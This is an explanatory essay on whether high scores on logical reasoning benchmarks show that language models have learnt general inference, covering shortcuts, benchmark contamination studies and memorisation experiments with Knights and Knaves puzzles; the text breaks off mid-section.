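# Do benchmark scores on logical reasoning show that language models have internalised how to reason?

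## What logic benchmarks ask and what a right answer can show

A logical reasoning benchmark is a set of problems whose answers follow from stated premises. Some benchmarks are fixed lists, while for others a program generates new problems. The score is the share of correct answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to test language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model answers a question by continuing the text. It can write out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results). OpenAI released an early and widely noticed reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

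Language models now score near the ceiling on many logic benchmarks, including questions from the American law-school entrance exam, but a high score doesn't by itself show that a model has learnt to reason. Learning to reason here means acquiring an internalised reasoning structure, a general procedure of inference that gives right answers to all problems under the same rule, whatever their wording or size. A model could get the same score because it met the problems, or thousands like them, in training, or because it responds to some feature of the question that gives the answer away.

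### The kinds of test

Several benchmarks take their questions from exams written for people. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 multiple-choice questions from the GMAT and the LSAT, the American admission tests for business and law schools. One describes places where drivers may choose whether to use headlights in good visibility. Drivers there who always use them have fewer collisions, yet laws that make headlights compulsory do not reduce collisions. The reader has to pick the best explanation for this discrepancy, which is that only very careful drivers use headlights when no law requires it.

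*LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 questions from China's civil service exam, translated into English. In one short question, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. It follows that somebody supervises a person who earns less, but nothing follows about Mark's pay. A third collection, AR-LSAT, contains the LSAT's logic games, in which the candidate must order, group or allocate people or things under a list of constraints. It has 2,064 questions with five options each, according to the survey *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

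Exam questions are well made, but they test more than logic. When Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's test questions by type, only 4.6% asked what follows from a set of premises. Far more asked for a flaw in an argument (11.7%), an assumption it needs (11.4%) or a fact that would weaken it (11.3%). The headlights question draws on common knowledge about careful drivers. A high score on ReClor is therefore at least as much evidence of critical reading as of deduction.

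*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) offers a cleaner test. Students and researchers wrote premises in ordinary English alongside a translation into first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "not", "and" and "or". A program then checked the answer labels against the formulas. The dataset has 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, with each conclusion labelled True, False or Unknown. One set lists six kinds of wild turkey, says that Tom is a wild turkey, and rules out five of the kinds for him. The conclusion that Tom belongs to the sixth kind is therefore True. The conclusion that Joey is a wild turkey is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. The Unknown label is useful because a model that relies on plausibility will tend to answer True or False instead.

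Other researchers have used programs to write entire benchmarks. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses small artificial worlds of facts and rules, with questions that need zero to five steps of inference. For example, if Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone both big and young is quiet, it takes three steps to infer that Charlie is quiet. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced the PrOntoQA benchmark, which needs only the rule called modus ponens: cats are carnivores, Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore. Some versions replace the animals with invented kinds, such as wumpuses and impuses, so that knowing about cats doesn't help.

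Generated problems are new each time and the experimenter can set their difficulty, but their language is repetitive. Han and colleagues count 101 distinct words and 48 distinct sentence structures in ProofWriter's half a million examples, compared with 4,351 words and 76 structures in FOLIO. A model trained on these generated problems could learn the sentence patterns as well as, or instead of, the logic.

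Puzzles are also easy to generate. In the house puzzles of *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), each house has one occupant, and the solver must work out everybody's name, drink, hobby and so on from a list of clues. In one three-house example, the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker cannot be in the first house. Another clue rules out the second house, so the milk drinker must be in the third and the cook in the second. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, or 216 for a three-by-three grid and more than 10^17 for a six-by-six one. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed on the larger grids. As a second measure of difficulty, Lin and colleagues count how often a standard logic solver runs into a contradiction and has to back up. Puzzles with no such conflicts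 can usually be solved by plain forward deduction.

Knights and Knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that she and Ben are both knaves. If she were a knight, this would be false, so she must be a knave. Her statement is therefore false, which means Ben must be a knight. MuSR scatters its premises through long stories, so the reader has to find them before combining them.

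### Routes to a right answer

The crudest way for a model to get an item right is to recall the answer from its training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The name, "appeal to ignorance", can hardly be derived by someone who hasn't read the definition, so the question tests recall. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their equivalents in a model's training data, can also turn an item meant to test inference into a test of recall.

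Seeing similar items in training can help a model almost as much as seeing the test item itself. Nwadike and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may still have to work out the next problem, while the second may be able to fill in a familiar template. They class this as "comprehension", meaning learned associations between pieces of text that survive some rewording. There is no sharp line between a template and a rule. A template that fits enough cases starts to behave like a rule, and the difference shows only in how wide a range of problems it works on.

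A shortcut is a feature of the question or the answer options that predicts the right answer without the intended inference. Yu and colleagues looked for shortcuts in ReClor by training five language models of the time on the answer options alone, without the passage or the question. These models picked the right option about 42 to 43% of the time, where chance would give 25%. On 440 of the 1,000 test questions, at least one model was right in all four of its training runs. When given the full text, RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest models, scored 75.5% on those 440 questions and 40.0% on the other 560. Graduate students did no better on the 440 (57.1%) than on the rest (67.2%), though only ten took part, with ten questions each. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a stronger model may rely less on these cues, but the cues are still in the questions.

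Generated problems have shortcuts too, and their makers do not always notice them at first. In an early form of PrOntoQA, the property in the question appeared exactly once in the premises, either with a "not" or without. To decide whether Sally the cat is a vertebrate, a model could find the one sentence about vertebrates and check it for a "not". InstructGPT, a 2022 model, gave almost perfect true-or-false answers on problems of this form. Saparov and He then added a distractor, a sentence such as "every insect is not a vertebrate", which has no bearing on Sally but means that checking for a "not" no longer settles the answer. Without the distractors, readers could not have told from the scores whether a model had deduced its answers or used the shortcut.

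One of the routes to a right answer that the benchmarks are meant to test is sound inference in writing, where each step follows from the ones before. This is easier to check than a bare answer. Tafjord and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, PRover, which also gave a proof with each answer. On questions five steps deep, PRover got 99.3% of the answers right but only 65.1% of the proofs, so about a third of its right answers came without a right proof. Their own system had the same answer score and got 86.4% of the proofs right. The marking was strict because a proof had to match a correct one exactly, so some of the failures were near misses.

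A model can also draw the inference inside the network and write down only the answer. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. They argue that a single pass cannot carry out such a search when the number of steps must grow with the problem. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because the model can read them and continue from there. On short problems, two or three inferences may well fit into the model's layers, so a lack of written steps does not show that the model made no inferences.

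### Four people in a line

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a task simple enough that the different routes to a right answer are easy to tell apart in principle. For example, a model is told that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Carl, and Carl is in front of Dan, and is asked whether Amy is in front of Dan.

The intended solution uses one rule, transitivity: if x is in front of y and y is in front of z, then x is in front of z.

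1. Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Carl, so Amy is in front of Carl.
2. Amy is in front of Carl, and Carl is in front of Dan, so Amy is in front of Dan.

A line of n people gives n − 1 premises, and relating the first person to the last takes n − 2 applications of the rule.

The shortcut is to notice that Amy is never the one behind in the premises. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one premise. "Amy is in front of Bob" is therefore enough to show that Amy is at the front and the answer is yes. If the question were whether Dan is in front of Amy, the single premise about Dan would also settle it. This argument is valid given the design of the task, but it links no premises together, and it works as well for a thousand people as for four. Jiang and Zhai themselves say that a model can succeed on very long lines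 without reconstructing the order.

Small changes to the problem show the difference between using the shortcut and applying the rule. If we add a premise that Eve is behind Dan and ask whether Bob is in front of Dan, the shortcut gives no answer, because Bob and Dan are each behind somebody in one premise and in front of somebody in another. Applying the rule once does give the answer. If we instead delete the premise about Bob and Carl from the original problem, the shortcut still gives "yes", because Amy is still never the one behind. But nothing now connects the first pair with the second, so the correct answer is "cannot tell". A cruder shortcut, "whoever the sentence names first is in front", fails even sooner, at the first premise that reads "Bob is behind Amy".

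All of these methods give the correct answer to the original problem. A model could also get it right by recalling a stored copy of the question, or by applying a template that gives a yes to any question running in the same direction as the premises.

### Competence and performance

Jiang and Zhai borrow the terms "competence" and "performance" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Applied to reasoning, competence is what a system can do in general, while performance is what it does on particular items under particular conditions. A benchmark score measures performance, but the claim that a model has learnt to reason is about competence.

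A right answer can come from a shortcut, as in the line of four. Nor does a wrong answer necessarily mean that the rule is missing. A person who understands addition will still sometimes make a mistake when adding a column of fifty numbers, or misread a digit.

Jiang and Zhai make competence testable by turning it into a condition on behaviour. They fix a rule, use a program to generate problems of any size that fall under it, and present each problem in several wordings that have the same answer. A model meets the condition only if it correctly answers every wording of every problem the program could generate. Because no experiment can cover them all, a test can show that a model fails the condition, but it can show success only over the range tested. In their own tests of the ordering task, even strong models failed the condition.

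This standard is stricter than the distinction it comes from, because Chomsky's speaker is allowed slips of the tongue. A single slip anywhere in an unlimited family of problems violates the standard, so no human would meet it either. It seems more sensible to treat it as an ideal and look at the pattern of failures. Occasional errors that gradually become more frequent as problems get longer look like slips in applying a rule, whereas errors that appear as soon as "in front of" is changed to "behind" look more like the model lacks the rule.

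If a model has internalised a reasoning structure, we can predict behaviour that would not necessarily occur if it relied on a shortcut, a template or a stored answer. Whether that structure resembles human reasoning is a separate question, known as cognitive alignment.

If a model applies a rule, rewording a problem without changing its logic should not change the model's answer. Invariance is the share of matched pairs on which the model gives the same answer to both versions, right or wrong. Robust correctness is the share on which it gets both versions right. If R is the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong and U the share with exactly one right, then robust correctness is R, invariance is R + D, and ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two versions, is R + U/2. A model with 90% accuracy can therefore have a robust correctness of 90%, if every error occurs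 in both versions, or only 80%, if no error does. Invariance on its own can mislead, because a model that answers yes to every question has an invariance of 100%.

A model that has learned the rule should also succeed on larger problems. The same rule applies to a line of four and a line of four hundred, so accuracy should fall only because of the ordinary difficulties of length, such as losing track of a premise. Stored answers do not help with larger problems, but the shortcut about the ends of the line works at any length. Testing on larger problems therefore proves little unless the test rules out such shortcuts.

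The remaining prediction is that if a model reaches "Amy is in front of Dan" by way of "Amy is in front of Carl" without writing out its steps, its internal states should represent that intermediate conclusion, and interfering with that representation should change the answer. The shortcut doesn't require the intermediate conclusion. The prediction is weaker for a model that writes out its steps, because it may hold the conclusion in its written text instead.

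### How much a right answer is worth

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model follows the rule if a shortcut would usually produce the same answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model following the rule gets 95% of a benchmark's items right and a model using a shortcut gets 85%. A right answer then favours the rule over the shortcut by 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1. On items where the shortcut gets only 25% right, a right answer favours the rule by 0.95 to 0.25, or 3.8 to 1.

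If the items are independent, the odds from each can be multiplied together. Three right answers in a row on the harder kind favour the rule by about 55 to 1, while the ordinary kind would take thirty-six in a row to give the same odds. A wrong answer on an ordinary item has a probability of 5% under the rule and 15% under the shortcut, so it favours the shortcut by 3 to 1. Most readers would find a score of 90 out of 100 on ordinary items impressive, but on these numbers it favours the shortcut by about 2.7 to 1.

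More items of the same kind help only if we know how accurate the shortcut is. If it is 85% accurate, twenty right answers in a row favour the rule by about 9 to 1. At 94%, they favour it by only about 1.2 to 1. At 95%, the shortcut is as accurate as the rule, and no number of items can separate the two. For real benchmarks, the shortcut's accuracy has to be estimated. The options-only test of Yu and colleagues is one way to do this, but it measures only the cues that those particular models found in the options, so it gives a lower bound on what shortcuts in ReClor can achieve. In PrOntoQA, the shortcut was close to 100% accurate until Saparov and He noticed it.

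## What the models had already seen in training

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions, and companies train language models on much of what is online, so a model's training data may include questions it is later tested on. An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but teaches how to solve the item.

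Developers try to remove test items from their training data, mostly by looking for matching text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for shared runs of thirteen words, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for shared strings of 50 characters. This method catches exact duplicates but not semantic ones, which pose the same problem in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A test task asks for the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and a training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test task into the training item, so a model that can solve one has what it needs to solve the other, even though the two texts share hardly any wording. In logic, a house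 puzzle with its colours changed to shapes and its clues reordered is a semantic duplicate of the original.

### Searching a training corpus

Most companies keep their training data private. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train on. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text, from which the model first learns to predict language, and all of the smaller post-training datasets that turn it into an assistant. This came to about 260 gigabytes. The search had three steps:

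1. An embedding model turned every benchmark item and every training text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. For each benchmark item, the researchers ranked the training texts by the similarity of their lists and took candidates from the top 0.1%.
3. For two programming benchmarks, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger one (Gemini 3 Pro) rechecked the pairs it had flagged.

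All of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, partly because the judge missed 30% of the hand-labelled CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But false positives could also inflate the figures, because the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates and a single match among a problem's hundred or more candidates was enough to count. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, but it makes the CodeForces figure less certain.

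The researchers then ran several standard filters over the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed about 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, probably removing the duplicates that are easiest to catch, so these results make the filters look somewhat worse than they are.

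The results for logic were different. For MuSR, the benchmark of long stories with scattered premises, a manual check of the closest matches found no duplicates. ZebraLogic, the benchmark of house puzzles, had few semantic duplicates but many exact ones. One post-training dataset, which the Olmo team used for reinforcement learning, contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set. For puzzles of four houses by four attributes or larger, the share was at least 70%. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since fixed the error.

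It's less clear how much these copies helped. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third, which included the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates in the second-stage data, so they attributed that gain to better general reasoning and the later one to training on test puzzles. If they are right, the larger gain came without any leak. The final model also still got two thirds of the test puzzles wrong, even though it had trained on half of them. Reinforcement learning normally uses the stored solution only to score the model's attempts, without showing it to the model, so this kind of leak may help less than leaked worked solutions would.

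### Training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates directly by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on them, that is, training the finished model further. For MuSR, they used its 250 murder mysteries. Each has two suspects and was generated from a logic tree, which sets out the facts that point to the murderer. They made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees, in some cases after changing branches that don't affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a worked solution for each training item. They trained the model on duplicates of half the mysteries, then tested it on the original versions of both halves.

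They did the same for ZebraLogic and MBPP. For each benchmark they also chose a control, a related test on which the model should score higher if it has become better at reasoning in general. The controls were TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic and HumanEval (programming) for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

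| Benchmark | Training items | Half trained on | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
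| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The model gained about 20 points on MuSR, and it gained as much on the mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had. Recall of particular stories can't explain this, so the model must have learnt something that works on MuSR mysteries in general. Its score on the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that a gain extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

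The model may have learnt how MuSR mysteries are put together. Their logic trees sort the evidence about a suspect under means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. Checking these headings one by one would help with every mystery from the same generator but might be of little use elsewhere. The worked solutions also mattered, since accuracy rose only to 81–83% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them.

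The lack of improvement on the control is weak evidence that the gain was shallow, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. If those puzzles are far too hard for the model, its reasoning could improve considerably without changing its score. The researchers recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

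It is also unclear whether the gain depends on duplicates. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts that were closest to MuSR by embedding, and accuracy barely moved (65–69%). They conclude that duplication drives the gains and similarity of topic does not. This seems too strong for MuSR. They had found nothing like a MuSR problem in the post-training data or the pretraining sample, so even the closest texts can't have given the model much relevant practice. A better comparison would be to train on new mysteries from the same generator, built on trees that appear nowhere in the test. Training on duplicates of one half of MuSR is already something like this for the mysteries in the unseen half, so the experiment may only show how much a model gains from practice on one type of puzzle.

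The ZebraLogic results do not fit the pattern well. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 on the other, but semantic duplicates barely helped. Training on puzzles that the researchers had reordered, relabelled and reworded all at once lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their written solutions too different in style from the test. If so, the model was learning something tied to the puzzles' wording, since the elimination steps are the same whether the houses have colours or shapes. However, about half of the ZebraLogic items were already in the model's earlier training data, so the experiment was not a clean one.

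On MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score as well, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Practice on short Python tasks evidently taught the model something useful for other short Python tasks, so the gain was not shallow.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates is unusual, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed them into ordinary data. Their search suggested that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item (40% of the top 0.1%). They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. Other runs used either exact copies or no duplicates. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the training set.

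| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

In all three models, the run with semantic duplicates ended 10 to 11 points above the clean run, which had none, on unseen mysteries. For Olmo, though, part of the gap appeared because the clean run got worse. After five passes, the clean run scored 57.4% and the run with duplicates scored 56.5%, so the duplicates had not yet helped. Over the next five passes, the clean run lost 6.4 points while the other gained 5.9. The two Qwen models (from the Chinese company Alibaba) give better evidence because their clean runs ended with higher scores than they started with.

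The exact copies clearly showed plain memorisation. After ten passes, the Qwen models correctly answered 99% and 100% of the mysteries they had seen in exact form, but only 66% and 75% of the others.

The rate is more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. Four in 10,000 is the estimate for a popular kind of programming exercise, while the search found a rate of zero for MuSR itself. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one training example in twenty was a MuSR mystery. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if a logic benchmark were as common in training data as simple Python tasks are. Puzzle types that are popular online may be nearly that common, but long generated murder mysteries probably are not.

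### Old tests and new ones

When the training data is private, researchers have to look for contamination indirectly. One way is to search the web for test questions. Reddy and Karmakar did this in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) and found that 13.8% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, were online with their answers. Another way is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores, and the best examples of this come from mathematics.

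For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems from 2021. The new set, called GSM1k, has the same number of solution steps and answers of similar size. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, where chance would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved about as many new problems (4.4 on average) as old ones (4.1).

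Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half.

Leaked test items explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, a sign that they had trained on it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36). One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic solutions had exposed it to the correct steps but not the problems. Another group of models had a few GSM8k problems in their published training data and showed almost no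 drop.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found much stronger signs of memorisation in the Qwen2.5 models. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and let it continue. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems that had been public for years, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the whole question. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in 2025, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%. It's hard to see how a model could reproduce the rest of a problem exactly unless it had seen the text before.

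The same contamination had misled researchers studying training methods. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 improved at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it already knew. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model getting used to the chat format, since the untrained model scored about as well without that format. The new problems were long sums, which differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so this comparison is less direct than the one with half-finished problems. It does show that the Qwen model had real ability as well as memorised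 answers, because after training with correct rewards it did better on the new sums than the best of sixteen attempts before training.

New editions of a yearly exam allow a similar comparison. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on recent competitions and compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American school competition. It found that many models did better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20%. Logic exams can be used the same way, and researchers have tested models on an LSAT released after the models' training cutoffs.

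A gap between a model's scores on an old test and a new one is good evidence of memorisation, but the lack of a gap is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models have learnt elementary reasoning, so leaked questions make little difference to their scores. They point out that Mistral's largest model had no gap although its smaller ones did, and the company is unlikely to have taken special care over the data for that model alone. But GSM1k resembles GSM8k as closely as its makers could manage, so a model that had learnt a method suited only to problems in this style would do equally well on both. The MuSR experiment is an example of this. After training, the model scored 20 points higher on mysteries it had never seen, so a fresh set of matched mysteries would not have revealed that practice had raised its score.

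### Tracing answers back to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked which training documents had made a given answer from a model more likely. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data.

The exact way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with a formula:

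influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer, and L(x) is the model's prediction error on document x. The gradient ∇L(x) describes how training on the document would shift the model's parameters, and ∇f how that shift would change the probability of the answer. The matrix H, which the researchers could only approximate, corrects for the shape of the error surface. A document has high influence if giving it slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more probable. To check the method, the researchers removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

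They compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 simple mathematical ones, which covered two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. For each question they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones with the smaller model, and for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones with the larger model. For 13 of the 20 sums, other documents in the sample contained answers to steps of the calculation but had little influence.

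The influential documents often contained a method. For the larger model, documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions, and among control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation.

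This is evidence that a model can extract a procedure from its training data and apply it to new numbers. But the tasks were very easy, and the researchers chose types that the models already got at least 80% right. They also sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, so rare documents outside the sample could contain the answers and have a large influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers. They did not examine the fine-tuning data, which is where the ZebraLogic copies turned up in Olmo 3, and they say that contamination remains a problem.

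### Learning a method from examples

Learning a method from examples does not count against a model's reasoning, just as learning to find a slope from a textbook does not count against a student's. If a model has learnt the slope formula from a few pages of code and can apply it to any two points, it has a general procedure for that task. Worked examples are an obvious source for an internalised reasoning structure. A method does count against the model if it stops working when the problems differ from the examples.

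The evidence on this test is mixed. The slope documents helped with questions that used different numbers, and practice on MBPP carried over to another programming benchmark. Practice on MuSR carried over to new MuSR mysteries, but the control was too hard, so we can't tell whether the benefit extended beyond them. On ZebraLogic, practice with relabelled puzzles did not even carry over to the originals. These results all come from models that are small by current standards, and larger ones may well generalise more widely from the same examples.

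Practice can be a legitimate way to learn, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that a model has learned a general rule, because a model relying on a narrow template will score better when its training data is full of problems in the same style. People who sit the LSAT also practise on past papers, but they have seen a few thousand questions at most. A model may have seen far more, and people outside the company usually can't check.

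Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that shallow generalisation doesn't matter if developers can bring every common task into the training data, because models will be useful anyway. That may be right about usefulness, but whether a model has learnt to reason depends on how it handles problems that the training data does not cover. To find out how widely a learnt method applies, researchers need to know exactly which problems a model has trained on, as they do when they train one themselves on Knights and Knaves puzzles and measure how much it memorises.

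## What models learn when the training puzzles are known

An experimenter who generates the training puzzles can compare a model's scores on those puzzles, on slightly altered copies and on puzzles it has certainly never seen. They can also change the training set, train again and see what difference it makes.

This control is complete only if the experimenter trains a model from scratch, which usually means a small one. Fine-tuning is practical for larger models, but they may retain skills or memorised material from their earlier training.

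### A puzzle as a truth assignment

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each of N people makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. Let Bᵢ stand for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for what person i says. A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so Bᵢ and Sᵢ must be both true or both false for every person:

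(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

A solution assigns true or false to each B so that the whole formula is true. Suppose Ann says "I am a knave or Ben is a knave", and Ben says "We are both knights". This puzzle has four assignments to check.

| Ann | Ben | Ann's statement | Ben's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
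| Knave | Knight | True | False | No |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No |

A puzzle with eight people has 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments, which a program can check instantly. Xie and colleagues kept only puzzles with exactly one solution.

Their program also perturbs the puzzles in two ways. A logic perturbation replaces one person's statement or a single claim inside it. If Ann instead says "I am a knave or Ben is a knight", both must be knights. The program ensures that the altered puzzle has a different solution, so a model that repeats a stored answer gets it wrong. A wording perturbation keeps the logic but changes the people's names, the role names or the order of the statements. One version swaps the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

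### A score for memorisation

Xie and colleagues combined accuracy and consistency into a memorisation score, LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a perturbation. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 45 of those 90 after the change, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.5 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. The score equals accuracy minus robust correctness, which is the share of puzzles the model solves both before and after the change. A low score is informative only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores zero.

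Random errors also raise the score. A model that had memorised nothing and failed a random fifth of all puzzles would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the two versions are equally hard and the errors are independent, a model with accuracy a scores a(1 − a), so random errors alone can't raise the score above 0.25.

The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini separately for each puzzle size from two to eight people. Most runs used 1,000 puzzles. Some runs gave the model only questions and answers, while others included reasoning steps written by a program. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 50%, twice what random slips could produce. These scores were higher for harder puzzles, and logic perturbations raised them more than most wording perturbations. The models were also less consistent on the puzzles they had trained on than on new ones,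 as expected if they had memorised some of the answers.

Swapping the roles had the largest effect. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept treating knights as truthful whatever the puzzle said. If so, the models failed to follow a stated definition, which is serious but different from being unable to deduce. A model could have a sound method for solving these puzzles and still apply it using the usual meaning of "knight".

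### Progress on unseen puzzles

The same models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. In the clearest case, training GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only raised its accuracy on unseen eight-person puzzles from near zero to 52%, compared with 1 in 256 for random guessing. It also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. Memorised answers would be almost no help on the unseen eight-person puzzles, because there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this type. Training on one size of puzzle generally raised accuracy on the others, and when there were 10,000 training puzzles, adding the reasoning steps usually raised it further.

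Memorisation and consistency can rise together. As Llama trained for longer, its memorisation score (LiMem) rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were perturbed. In an invented example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 90% while that share falls from 80% to 50%, LiMem rises from 0.32 to 0.45.

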